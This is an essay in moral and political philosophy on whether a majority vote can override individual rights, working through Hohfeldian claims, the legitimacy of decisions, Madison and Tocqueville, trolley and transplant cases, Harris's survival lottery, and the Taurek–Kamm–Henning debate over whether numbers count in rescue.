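# Can a majority override individual rights?

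## Rights, majorities and what it means to override a right

Under majority rule, the option with more than half the votes binds everyone, including the people who voted against it. Individual rights protect a person against other people, and often against the state. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) say liberal democracy combines majority rule with protection for minority rights, and they warn that limits on majorities can subvert democracy as well as support it. Philosophers and constitution-makers have long argued about what should happen when a majority wants something that a person has a right to refuse.

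Suppose that Ruth, Tom and Peter share a house and settle household matters by vote. Ruth wanted to put the bins out on Thursdays but was outvoted, so she now puts them out on Wednesdays. Tom then proposes that Ruth's car should belong to all three of them. All three speak and vote, and the motion passes two to one. Few people would conclude that Tom may now take the car. Yet the same procedure bound Ruth over the bins, so the difference must lie in what they voted on. The car was Ruth's, and the other two had a duty to her to leave it alone.

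### Claim rights and duties

People use the word "right" for several different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, by far the most widely followed way of sorting them comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Ruth's right over her car is mainly what Hohfeld called a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, since her employer has a duty to her to pay them. A child's claim against abuse puts a duty on everyone else and does not depend on a contract or promise.

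The duty in a claim right is owed to a particular person. Tom owes his to Ruth, so he wrongs her by taking the car, and she is the one who can release him from the duty. If she says he can borrow the car, she uses what Hohfeld called a power, an ability to change someone's rights or duties. A person has an immunity when other people lack the power to change that person's rights. Ownership normally includes an immunity, so neither Tom nor Peter can give away Ruth's claim to her car. Anyone who defends the vote therefore has to explain how the two of them gain this power by agreeing with each other when neither has it alone. One possible answer is that Ruth gave it to them when she moved in and accepted house votes. But even consent may have limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) reports that John Locke, who based political authority on consent, held that consent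 could not empower a government "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects.

Rights also differ in where they come from. Legal rights come from a society's laws, and moral rights rest on moral reasons. Someone whose friend has promised to help them move has a moral right to that help, though no court would enforce it. A legislature can create and repeal legal rights, but the dispute is about moral rights. On a reason-based account, people have moral rights because sound arguments show that they do, whether or not anyone agrees. On a recognition account, a right exists only where a community acknowledges and upholds it, so the community's decisions matter much more.

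Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without sufficient justification. The distinction comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a pie cooling on a window sill. John is starving, so he is permitted to eat the pie, but he should still apologise to the owner and pay for it if he can. It is hard to see why he would owe anything if the owner's right had vanished. Similarly, if Peter collapses and Tom grabs Ruth's keys to drive him to hospital, Tom infringes her right without violating it, and he owes her an explanation and the cost of the petrol.

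A person who says "we voted on it" might mean that the vote justified acting against Ruth's right, or that it removed the right. The test is whether the housemates still owe her something for the car, which they do only in the first case.

### Just, legitimate and binding decisions

A decision can be unjust and still legitimate, meaning that officials may rightly enforce it. If an elected council adopts a parking scheme that is somewhat unfair to night workers, most people would accept that wardens may issue tickets under it until the council changes it. If a self-appointed committee imposed a perfectly fair scheme on the same streets by force, that scheme would be just but illegitimate, because the committee would have no right to impose it.

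Philosophers disagree about how legitimacy relates to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the two main positions. John Rawls thought that just institutions were always legitimate, but that unjust ones could be legitimate too. Philip Pettit separates justice and legitimacy completely, so a state that imposes a just order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate. A person may have a procedural claim, which is a claim to a say in decisions that affect her, and someone can wrong her by ignoring it even when the outcome is the one she should have had. This complaint is easier to state on Pettit's view than on Rawls's.

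Whether people must obey is a separate question. When an authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers ordinarily have a reason to keep to it because the authority set it, even if 60 would have been better. Theorists call this a content-independent reason. Ronald Dworkin and others have argued that a state may be entitled to issue commands that its citizens have no obligation to obey. Some theorists replace the duty to obey with a weaker duty not to interfere with enforcement. If Ruth has a duty to obey, she must hand over the keys. If she has only the weaker duty, she may refuse but may not fight Tom for them. If she has neither, she may hide the car.

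A content-independent reason can have limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose instructions determine what employees do at work. The instructions displace an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but they might not displace the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a household majority could have this kind of authority over the bins but not over the car.

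Legitimacy also has a purely descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. In this sense, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. If Ruth grew up thinking that house votes settle everything, she may give up the car without resentment, but we still wouldn't know whether Tom was entitled to it.

### Four ways to override a right

"Override" covers at least four things that a majority might do, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

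The majority might act against a right in a single case, as when the housemates take Ruth's car tonight without changing the rules of ownership. Ruth still has her right to the car, and the question is whether the housemates had a good enough reason to infringe it.

The majority might instead limit the right by a general law. If a town bans cars from its centre on Sundays, Ruth can do less with her car, but so can everyone who voted for the ban. Sharing the burden gives the majority some reason to be careful, but this safeguard is incomplete because a law that formally applies to everyone can affect only a few in practice. James Madison, who helped to draft the US Constitution, made this point about taxes on different kinds of property in *The Federalist 10* (1787), where he wrote that every shilling the larger party loads onto the smaller "is a shilling saved to their own pockets".

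A legislature could go further and abolish the legal protection, so that the police no longer return taken cars and the courts no longer hear their owners' complaints. Sometimes a legal immunity prevents this. The US Congress has no constitutional power to make citizens kneel daily before a cross, so a vote to require it would create no legal duty, and courts with the power of judicial review could refuse to apply it. Where there is no such immunity, the repeal is legally valid and Tom commits no offence by driving off. But if Ruth also had a moral right to the car, he still wrongs her, because the repeal has only taken away her legal remedy.

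The hardest case is when a majority defines what a right includes. Someone has to settle some of these details, because nobody can work out by reflection alone whether a driver facing a flashing yellow light or one facing a flashing red should go first. Locke thought that even natural law, the moral law he believed existed before government, was too unspecific to rule a society. But suppose the housemates vote that owning a car never included evenings when the owner stays home. On their account, Tom takes nothing of Ruth's when he drives her car away on one of those evenings.

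A theory called specificationism gives this move some philosophical support. Specificationists hold that every right has all its exceptions built in, so rights never conflict. Thomson and Joel Feinberg raised several objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The first is that nobody could list all the exceptions to even the simplest right. The second is that the theory has trouble explaining why John should pay for the pie. The third is that a right that already includes every exception can only be the conclusion of an argument about who should prevail, not a premise in it. This third objection is the most serious one for votes, because if Ruth's right is whatever remains after the majority defines it, she can never use it to argue that the majority got the definition wrong.

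### More good, or more votes

Someone might argue for overriding a person's right because doing so would do more good in total, or because more people voted for overriding it than against. These are different arguments, but they are easy to confuse because both rely on numbers.

Suppose a community of 100 people votes on a measure that would give 51 of them 1 unit of benefit each and leave the other 49 worse off by 10 units each. Suppose also that the units measure the same thing for everyone and that people vote for their own interests. The measure passes by 51 votes to 49. The winners gain 51 units in total and the losers lose 490, so the community is worse off by 439. Anyone who cares only about total good should oppose the measure. If instead 49 people would gain 10 units each and 51 would lose 1 each, the majority would defeat a measure that would have left the community better off by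 439.

More generally, let *y* people vote yes and gain *g* each, while *n* people vote no and lose *l* each. The measure passes when *y* is greater than *n*. It increases total good when *yg* is greater than *nl*. The two tests always agree if everyone has the same amount at stake, so that *g* equals *l*. Otherwise they can give different results, because a ballot records which side a person is on but not how much she stands to lose. If each loss is ten times the size of each gain, a measure put to 100 voters needs at least 91 yes votes to increase total good. At 91 votes to 9, the gains come to 91 units and the losses to 90.

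If 91 people each gain 1 unit and 9 people each lose 10, both the vote and the total benefit favor the measure. But if the measure took something that the nine had a right to, they would have the same complaint as before. Adding up benefits so that many small interests together outweigh one person's large one is called aggregation, and a right is usually supposed to offer some protection against it. Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game because they beat ordinary social aims. Some philosophers treat rights as side constraints, which are limits on how others may treat a person, even to bring about a better result.

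Philosophers disagree about how strong the protection is. Alan Gewirth argued that at least one right is absolute, the right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. Critics reply that it might be permissible to kill one person to save a billion. If they are right, the billion lives saved justify the killing, whether or not anyone voted for it. That justification would not extend to killing someone whose death would save no one, even if a billion people voted for it. Majority voting needs a different defence, most plausibly that it is a fair way for equals to decide when they disagree.

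### The tyranny of the majority

Madison worried about majorities because he could not see what would restrain them. In *Vices of the Political System of the United States* (1787), he imagined three people, two of whom have an interest opposed to the rights of the third, and asked whether the third would be secure. He thought not, and he expected two thousand people to treat one thousand no better. Prudence might restrain them, but people forget their long-term interests. Concern for reputation does little when the majority's own opinion sets the standard, and religion can drive oppression as well as check it. *The Federalist 10* added that legislators are judges in their own cause. Creditors and debtors, for example, both vote on laws about debts, and the larger side wins. Voting can defeat a minority faction, but it lets a majority faction sacrifice "both the public good and the rights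 of other citizens", which Madison listed as two separate losses. He hoped that a large republic would contain so many competing interests that an oppressive majority would seldom form, and he had less faith in written guarantees. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson in October 1788, he wrote that he had seen Virginia's bill of rights violated every time it ran against "a popular current".

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French observer of the United States, asked in the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835) why anyone who would refuse unlimited power to one man should grant it to many, since people do not change character by gathering together. He wrote that a wronged American had nowhere to turn, because the majority formed public opinion, elected the legislature and filled the juries. He conceded that abuses were infrequent but complained that nothing reliable prevented them. His own limit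 on majorities was justice, which he described as a law made by the majority of mankind. This is an odd foundation for the limit, since it relies on a bigger majority. Tocqueville also thought that a majority could silence dissenters by shunning them, a worry that the English philosopher John Stuart Mill developed in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that people had first feared the tyranny of the majority as something that public officials would do, but that society can enforce its wishes without them. The penalties are usually milder than the law's, yet social tyranny "leaves fewer means of escape" because it reaches so far into everyday life. Tom and Peter, for example, could stop speaking to Ruth until she gave up the car, without holding a vote. She has no claim right to their conversation, so each of them might stay within his rights even though together they made it very hard for her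 to keep hers.

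## Killing one to save five, and what a vote would change

Philosophers have tested how far a right protects one person against the interests of many by imagining cases where someone can save five people by killing one. Nobody votes in the usual versions, so these cases test whether saving more lives could by itself justify the killing.

### The driver, the bystander and the surgeon

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only switch it to another track. Five workmen are straight ahead and a sixth is on the other track, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless he punishes someone for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so he can satisfy the mob only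 by framing and executing an innocent man. Both choices trade one life for five, yet most people find the judge's choice appalling.

Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he owes a negative duty to all six men and should do the least injury he can. If the judge refuses, he injures nobody and only fails to help the hostages, and a duty to help is usually weaker than a duty not to injure. Foot noted that even a parent with starving children may not commit murder to feed them.

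In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the judge with a surgeon. Two of the surgeon's patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and the man declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate. Foot's distinction explains this well, since the surgeon would be killing one person to avoid letting five die.

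But Thomson also changed the tram case. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, and the same is true of the surgeon. Thomson thought it was still permissible for him to throw the switch, and most people agree. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye, 2014) cites research by John Mikhail in which 90% of subjects said it was permissible to divert the trolley and 92% said it was wrong to perform the transplant. If they are right about both, the difference between killing and letting die cannot fully explain why one is permissible and the other is wrong.

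### Thomson's account of 1985

Thomson thought two facts about the bystander explained the difference. He saves the five by redirecting the threat to one person, and the steps he takes to do this do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. The surgeon, by contrast, does not redirect his patients' organ failure to the young man, and he infringes the young man's rights by cutting him open.

She used other cases to show that each condition matters. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five hospital patients, and the only pump that can hold it up will send lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thought it wrong to start the pump, because the fumes would be a new threat. If fumes from the building next door were already drifting towards the five, she thought it would be permissible to deflect them towards the one. In another case, a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only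 by pushing a very large man into its path. This does redirect the trolley from five people to one, but pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unharmed, whereas turning a trolley onto a side track would wrong nobody if it somehow missed the man standing there.

Thomson called this permission a "distributive exemption". If something is going to do harm anyway, people may arrange for it to harm fewer people. She admitted that it was not clear to her why exactly these cases should be exempt, so her account is better at identifying the permissible cases than at explaining why they are permissible.

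The exemption also has limits that matter for public decisions. In one version, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. A convalescent is having lunch there when a trolley threatens five workers on another track. The mayor is next to the switch, but Thomson thought it would be wrong for him to turn the trolley onto the disused track, because his official promise had given the convalescent a right against him. She was surprised that some people disagreed.

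Even in the original case, Thomson did not conclude that the man on the side track had no right to object. If the main track were empty, turning the trolley onto him would plainly infringe his right to life. It is hard to see how five people on the main track could remove that right when the surgeon's five patients do not remove the young man's. She therefore suggested that the bystander infringes the man's right without violating it, meaning that he wrongs the man but the circumstances permit it.

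### Her change of mind in 2008

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. In Shaver's reconstruction of her argument, *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), the bystander can let the five die, turn the trolley onto the other man, or turn it onto himself. Morality does not require him to give up his own life, but if he is unwilling to do so to save the five, he may not sacrifice someone else's. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012), Thomson compared him to someone who wants to give to Oxfam, doesn't feel like using his own money, and steals someone else's.

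Thomson then removed the third option. A bystander who would not have sacrificed himself still may not sacrifice the other man. If he would have sacrificed himself, the objection is that the other man has not consented and has no duty to. Thomson thus returned to Foot's view, on which the driver may still turn the trolley because otherwise he will kill five people himself.

Shaver doubts that a person's unwillingness to bear a loss can settle whether he may impose it on someone else. Suppose someone would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. That reflects badly on him, but if he can save the five by blackening another person's toenail, he still ought to do it. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) adds that Thomson confuses imposing a loss on someone with demanding that he volunteer for it. A person may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off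 it towards one other man, even if she would not do so if the trolley would bounce towards her instead. Kamm also argues that Foot's view gives the driver too much freedom. If the driver could stop the trolley only by pressing a button that dropped a man in front of it, he would be choosing between killing five and killing one, yet it would be wrong to press the button.

Nye thinks that Thomson's argument will not persuade anyone who already accepts turning the trolley, but he agrees that the bystander's act and the surgeon's are either both permissible or both wrong. He tries to show this by converting one case into the other through eleven changes, none of which seems morally relevant. William FitzPatrick thinks one act can be permissible and the other wrong. According to Lillehammer's summary in the collection *The Trolley Problem* (2023), FitzPatrick holds that reasonable norms for sharing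 risk in public spaces allow the bystander to turn the trolley.

The toenail example is a good answer to the part of Thomson's argument that depends on what the bystander would have done, but not to her point about consent, because a person has a duty to give up a toenail to save five lives, while the man on the track has no duty to give up his life. If turning the trolley is wrong because he does not consent, a vote might help only if it could supply his consent or make it unnecessary.

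### Five votes to one

Suppose the six workers can reach the bystander by radio and vote on whether he should throw the switch. The five on the main track vote yes, and Sam, the man on the side track, votes no.

The five vote yes because they will die otherwise, so counting both their lives and their ballots as reasons to turn the trolley counts the same thing twice. Two variations test whether the ballots matter in themselves. If the five were unconscious and could not vote, the reasons Thomson gave in 1985 would still allow the bystander to save them. If the trolley were heading for the five workers' empty van and they voted five to one to send it at Sam instead, turning it would be murder. So if Thomson's reasons are sound, the bystander does not need a vote to turn the trolley, and a vote without those reasons would not justify turning it.

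Being in the majority also doesn't show that people have a good claim to win. Thomson imagined that the five might be gangsters in workmen's clothes who had tied the sixth man to the side track, hoping that someone would turn the trolley onto him. They too would vote to turn it. Rodin, in *Weighing Individual Versus Group Rights*, points out that a person attacked by five culpable aggressors may kill all five to save his own life. He would keep that right even if the attackers voted against it.

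A ballot can still matter as a statement about the voter's own life. Suppose two of the five vote no because they do not want Sam to die for them. Their votes matter because the two have given up their claim to be saved in this way, not because the vote is now tied at three to three. The bystander is now weighing three lives against one. *Tooley and the Trolley* (Fischer, 1991) describes a view on which all six people have an equal claim that the trolley not run them over, and the five claims together give the bystander a reason to turn it. On this view, the claims exist before anyone votes. Each worker can waive his own claim, but the five cannot waive Sam's.

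If Sam had voted yes, he would have consented, and the other five votes would not have been needed to justify turning the trolley onto him. He refused by voting no. Taking part in a vote is poor evidence of consent when people who abstain are bound as well, and Sam would have lost five to nothing if he had abstained. Thomson rejected the similar suggestion that track workers accept such risks when they take the job. Nobody asks them to accept those risks, and turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if the six were children.

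If the vote bound Sam as a majority decision normally binds a minority, he would also have to stand still and let the trolley hit him. Kamm argues that even if the bystander may turn the trolley, the man on the side track may send it back if he can, because he has no duty to sacrifice himself. She contrasts this with a military draft, which people ordinarily may not resist. Saving five lives might give the bystander a good reason to throw the switch, but that does not show that Sam has a duty to submit. The vote would have to create that duty, and it is hard to see how the votes of five people trying to survive could do so.

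Asking Sam respects his procedural claim to a say. He might know something the others don't, such as that the switch is broken, or he might volunteer. But if he objects, the bystander has only learned for certain that acting would go against Sam's will.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will die

The result changes if the workers vote before they know where they will be. Suppose they learn that a runaway trolley will come down the main track that day. The foreman will randomly send five of them there and one to the side track. Before he does, they must vote on whether anyone should turn the trolley.

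| Risk of death | If nobody turns the trolley | If someone turns the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six, at breakfast | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Each worker on the main track, once places are known | 1 | 0 |
| The worker on the side track, once places are known | 0 | 1 |

At breakfast, before the six workers know their places on the tracks, a rule of turning the trolley cuts each worker's risk of death from about 83% to about 17%. If they care only about their own survival, all six will vote for it. This is called prior consent, which means that everyone affected agrees to a rule before anyone knows who will lose by it. If they vote an hour later, when they are in their places on the tracks, the result will be five to one in favor.

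The same number of lives is at stake in both votes, but at breakfast each worker accepts a risk to himself in return for avoiding a much larger one. Once the workers know their places, the five on the main track accept no risk and impose certain death on Sam. Unanimity matters at breakfast because it means Sam agreed. If the breakfast vote were five to one, this justification would not apply to the person who voted no.

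Unanimity also depends on the places being random. Suppose the foreman tends to send the newest worker to the side track, and let *p* be the chance that he does so. The newest worker's risk is 1 − *p* if nobody turns the trolley and *p* if someone does, so he should agree to turning it only if *p* is below one half. If *p* is 0.6, turning the trolley raises his risk from 40% to 60% and lowers each of the others' from 92% to 8%. The vote would then be five to one even at breakfast, and the majority would make themselves safer by putting the newest worker in more danger.

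If all six agreed, Sam has a weaker complaint when he finds himself on the side track. He wanted the others to take the same risk for his benefit, and they did. But he may not have lost the right to change his mind. A patient who signed a consent form last week can still refuse the operation this morning, and most people would want at least as much freedom over whether to be killed.

In the standard trolley case, the workers never met beforehand to agree on a rule. We can say only that they would have agreed if asked, which is a good reason to think the rule would have been in their interests but a weaker reason to treat them as bound by it. Similarly, if Ruth would gladly have sold Tom her car last year but he never made an offer, he cannot take it now and leave her the money.

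### The same odds for the surgeon

The same arithmetic applies to the surgeon. Six people who did not know which of them would have healthy organs would face a 5/6 risk of death if he refused to operate and a 1/6 risk if he operated. In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) argue that all six would therefore agree to the killing. They use the veil of ignorance, a device associated with Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics uses the same odds in an imagined epidemic and concludes that killing one innocent person to save five is always permissible, at least if morality depends on results (consequentialism) or on principles people would agree to (contractualism).

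The young man in the clinic could object that he was never behind a veil. He knows he is healthy, and nobody offered him this bargain. John Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), described a society that applies the bargain to everyone. When at least two patients need transplants and no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer randomly picks the number assigned to a suitable donor, and doctors kill that person for the organs. People who have ruined their own health cannot benefit.

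Harris argued that such a scheme might give everyone a better chance of reaching old age. If 500 people in a population of one million die each year for lack of organs, and each donor can save five of them, the lottery would kill 100 people a year and save 500. The average annual risk of dying from either cause would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000, or to 1 in 4,000 if each donor could save only two people.

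Harris answered many of the obvious complaints. He argued that nobody would need to live in terror, because the chance of being chosen might be smaller than the chance of dying on the roads. To the complaint that the lottery kills innocent people, he replied that the patients are innocent too and that refusing to save them may also amount to killing them. Foot would reject this step. J. G. Hanink objected, as Harris (1978) reports, that saving the patients through the lottery requires intending the donor's death, whereas a doctor who fails to save them need not intend theirs. Harris had already suggested that the patients want only the organs and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. That reply is weak. Foot had mocked similar reasoning with the example of trapped cavers who claim they did not want to kill the man blocking the exit, only to blow him into small pieces.

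Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, proposed making membership in the lottery voluntary. If people joined with full knowledge of the terms, he thought, it would be hard to say that the lottery infringed their rights. He objected instead that it would save fewer lives than Harris hoped, because people would have less reason to look after themselves. A member could eat badly, wear out his heart and receive a healthier person's. Officials could not realistically work out who had caused their own illness, and the alternative would be to regulate nearly everything members ate and did.

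Singer's problem also makes unanimous agreement harder to reach. In the example above, a careful person might have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of needing an organ, and the lottery would double her risk of death to 1 in 10,000. She has a good reason to stay out, and if a majority made the lottery compulsory, it would use her body to reduce its own risk. The argument from better odds therefore supports a voluntary lottery much more strongly than one adopted by majority vote.

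Anyone who rejects even the voluntary lottery cannot defend the bystander with the 5/6 and 1/6 figures alone. They need another difference between him and the surgeon, such as Thomson's redirected threat or FitzPatrick's norms for public spaces. Steuwer's *One by one* raises a more general doubt about how far the veil of ignorance is compatible with respecting people as separate individuals. That respect requires taking each person's point of view separately, which the veil makes difficult by turning five people's gain and one person's death into the prospects of a single chooser.

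### Is it irrational to forbid one killing that would prevent five?

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, which forbid violating one person's rights even to reduce the total number of violations. He reasoned that there are only separate people with their own lives, and no larger social being that gives up a part of itself for its own good. A person sacrificed for others does not get a greater good in return. Nozick left open whether the constraints would still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

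Nozick recognised that this could look irrational. Suppose a villain will murder five people unless Peter murders one. If murder is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid a murder that would prevent five others.

Thomson replied that killing five people can be worse than killing one without making it permissible for Peter to kill one. Peter is not choosing between killing five and killing one, since the villain would do the other killings. She thought killing the one would be wrong even if the same person would be the killer either way. Suppose the surgeon poisoned his five patients to inherit their money and now regrets it. If he does not save them, he will have murdered five people, but he still may not cut up the young man. This example counts against the common suspicion that people who respect side constraints only want to keep their own wrongdoing to a minimum, since the surgeon would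 have killed fewer people if he operated.

Foot discussed a related argument that, without such a limit, anyone could make it our duty to do terrible things by threatening to do something worse. This explains why the limit is useful when people might make such threats, but not why the repentant surgeon must respect it.

Kamm describes the view that side constraints reflect people's status, which comes before any attempt to promote their good. In other work she develops this into an account of inviolability. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not harm her to achieve some further goal. If killing one person to prevent five murders were permissible, everyone would be a little less inviolable, including the five who survived. If it is forbidden, more people might be murdered. Their murderers would wrong them, but the victims would keep their status, because it depends on what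 others are permitted to do to them, which a murder does not change.

This removes the apparent contradiction, because a side constraint is no longer meant to keep the number of killings down. But it does not prove that people have the status Kamm describes. A critic could also ask why it matters more that nobody may kill us for the sake of others than that others must do what is needed to save us. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell similarly argue that giving one person a right not to be killed, but giving the five no right to be saved, favours whoever happens to have healthy organs already.

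If Nozick and Kamm are right, none of the five may have Sam killed for their own benefit, and agreeing with one another does not give them permission, just as it did not give Tom and Peter permission in the case of Ruth's car.

### Rights as rules worth keeping

Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, can also defend rights. They argue that people should usually treat rights as firm rules because this has better results than judging case by case. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell point out that if the public learned that a surgeon had killed a patient for his organs, people might avoid doctors and many more could die. Suppose the scandal would cause 1,000 deaths. The operation saves four lives on balance, so it does more harm than good in expectation if the chance that the public finds out is more than 1 in 250. A surgeon could rarely be that sure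 of secrecy, and asking the patients to vote first would make secrecy less likely.

They also suggest that the operation may horrify us because we have learned a rule that is nearly always right, which would make our horror unreliable in the rare case where killing is best. If someone insists that there would be no scandal and no mistake, a utilitarian can accept that the surgeon should operate. Critics object that the young man's protection then depends on what happens to other people, and disappears when his death would be useful enough.

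People who believe in side constraints also face a difficult choice. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell imagine a procedure that would kill one patient but produce organs for a million people. An absolutist forbids it, and may even have to forbid a procedure that would certainly save millions and carried only a tiny risk of killing the patient. A moderate allows it at some point but has to say why a million lives are enough when five are not. The moderate can reasonably answer that many sensible limits have no exact boundary. Someone must still decide when the stakes are high enough, and a community might well do so by vote. The vote would settle how many lives justify infringing the patient's right, but a larger majority would not add to the number of lives saved.

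## Two islands and one boat: voting on whom to rescue

One castaway, A, is starving on an island, and two others, B and C, are starving on another. The captain of a lifeboat has time to reach only one island. Unlike the surgeon, the captain can save the larger group without harming anyone, since whoever he leaves behind will die of hunger. A vote is therefore more likely to settle the matter here than in the trolley case. Most people think the captain should save B and C, but it is hard to explain why without aggregation, which lets two people's claims together outweigh A's.

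### Taurek's challenge

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that anyone has a duty to save the larger group just because it is larger. In his main example, a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. If David owned the drug, he could take it without wronging the strangers. Taurek thought that a friend of David's who owned it could give it to him for the same reason. If the five deaths were so much worse that any impartial person would have to prevent them, liking David would be a poor excuse for letting them happen.

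Taurek imagined David answering the claim that five deaths would be worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because he would want to preserve as much value as possible. But he cared about people's losses because of what they meant to the people who suffered them. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin, giving each a 50% chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side. Many readers have taken this to be a duty, but *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) points out that Taurek only said what he would do. On his view, the captain may sail to either island.

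Taurek knew it would look strange if a Coast Guard captain tossed a coin and then left a crowd to die in a volcanic eruption. He accepted that the captain might have a duty to go to the crowd, but he traced it to an agreement among the islanders who own the ship. Like the track workers at breakfast, they could all agree to save the larger group if none of them knew where he would be when the volcano erupted. But a minority who live permanently at the south end have much less reason to agree. Taurek thought it would be less hypocritical for the northerners to force the policy on them than to lecture them about morality.

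### Kamm's balancing argument

Kamm tried to show that the captain must save B and C even if he never adds their claims together. The captain first compares A with B. Their interests balance, so he could go to either island. He then considers C. Nobody is left to balance her interest, so he must save B and C. T. M. Scanlon, who judges moral principles by the objections that individuals could make to them, made a similar argument. C can complain that her life made no difference if the captain may still choose either island, as he could have done without her there.

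Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that this argument adds claims together after all. If the captain compares people one at a time, he finds that A ties with B and also with C. C breaks the first tie only because he is still counting B's claim. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, agrees with Otsuka, but also reports a defence by Rahul Kumar, who says that B gains no strength from C's claim and is simply lucky to be with her. This defence adequately describes B's position, but it doesn't explain why A has to lose.

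C's complaint is also weaker than it sounds. In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett (2009) replies that C does make a difference on a view like Taurek's, because a captain who goes to save B must now take C as well. Her presence doesn't require the captain to go to her island, but anyone who insists that it should is just restating the view that numbers count.

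Refusing to add claims together also creates a problem, which Otsuka illustrates in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* with three pills and four people who have lost the use of all their limbs. For each of the first three people, one pill would restore both arms and more pills would do nothing further. The fourth would regain one limb per pill. Each pill would do more for one of the first three than for the fourth, so it seems each of the three should get one. But if the fourth took all three pills, he would regain three limbs, while none of the others could regain more than two. Comparing people one at a time now favours giving him all the pills, but each pill would still do more for one of the others, so the comparisons never settle who should get them.

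### Henning's vote

Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, starts from the castaways' procedural claims rather than their claims to help. Their claims to help conflict because the boat can go to only one island, but the captain can satisfy all their procedural claims equally because all three people can share in the decision.

Henning's first premise is that everyone affected by a rescue has an equal claim to a say, which the rescuer should respect. Similarly, doctors may not operate on a patient without her consent, even when the operation would be good for her. Henning imagines that the castaways radio the captain and unanimously ask him to toss a coin. The captain thinks this is a tragic mistake and may say so, but Henning thinks he should do as they ask, since their lives are at stake and he is only lending his boat.

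Taurek would have let the boat's owner decide, as David may decide what to do with his own drug. Henning answers that David both owns the drug and needs it to live, whereas the captain only owns the boat. If the captain refused to sail to either island, other people could take the boat without his permission to save the castaways.

The second premise is that respecting these claims means giving each person as much influence as impartiality permits. The third is that majority decision does this better than any other procedure. To support the third, Henning relies on Kenneth May's proof that, with two options, majority decision is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. With more than two options, Henning lets the one with the most votes win. His fourth premise is that if everyone votes for her own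 rescue, the winning option will save at least as many people as any other.

| How the castaways vote | Result | What the captain should do |
|---|---|---|
| A for her own island, B and C for theirs | 2 to 1 | Save B and C |
| All three for a coin toss | 3 to 0 | Toss a coin |
| A and B for a coin toss, C for her own island | 2 to 1 | Toss a coin |
| A and B for A's island, C for her own | 2 to 1 | Save A |

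The last result could easily happen if B were A's mother. On Henning's argument, the captain would then no longer have a reason to prefer the larger group. Henning compares this to the waiting lists for donor organs in many countries, which admit patients who need several organs even though treating one of them typically means letting several others die. He sees nothing wrong with this if the people affected helped to set the rules democratically.

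Henning avoids the double counting in the trolley workers' vote by counting only the ballots. But if the captain interrupts the castaways before they can announce their decision, and goes to save B and C because there are two of them, Henning holds that the captain has ignored all three procedural claims, even if the castaways had voted for this. As far as those claims go, the captain might as well have saved A. Many people will find this hard to accept, since C would have died if he had. Henning leaves room for other reasons to save the two, but if those reasons depend on their number, the dispute with Taurek over whether numbers should count starts again.

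Muñoz challenges the third premise. A unanimity rule also treats everyone equally, because it gives each person the same veto. Majority decision gives people more power to break ties but less power to create them than unanimity does, and Muñoz asks why breaking ties should matter more. In a rescue, a fairly good answer is that if A, B and C disagree under a unanimity rule, they have decided nothing, and the choice goes back to the captain, who has the least at stake.

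### Drawing a ballot

Supporters of lotteries could accept most of this argument but replace the count with a draw. Each castaway would cast a ballot, and the captain would pick one at random and follow it. If everyone voted for herself, A would have a one in three chance of rescue instead of none. Unlike the odds in an ordinary coin toss, these odds would depend on how the castaways voted.

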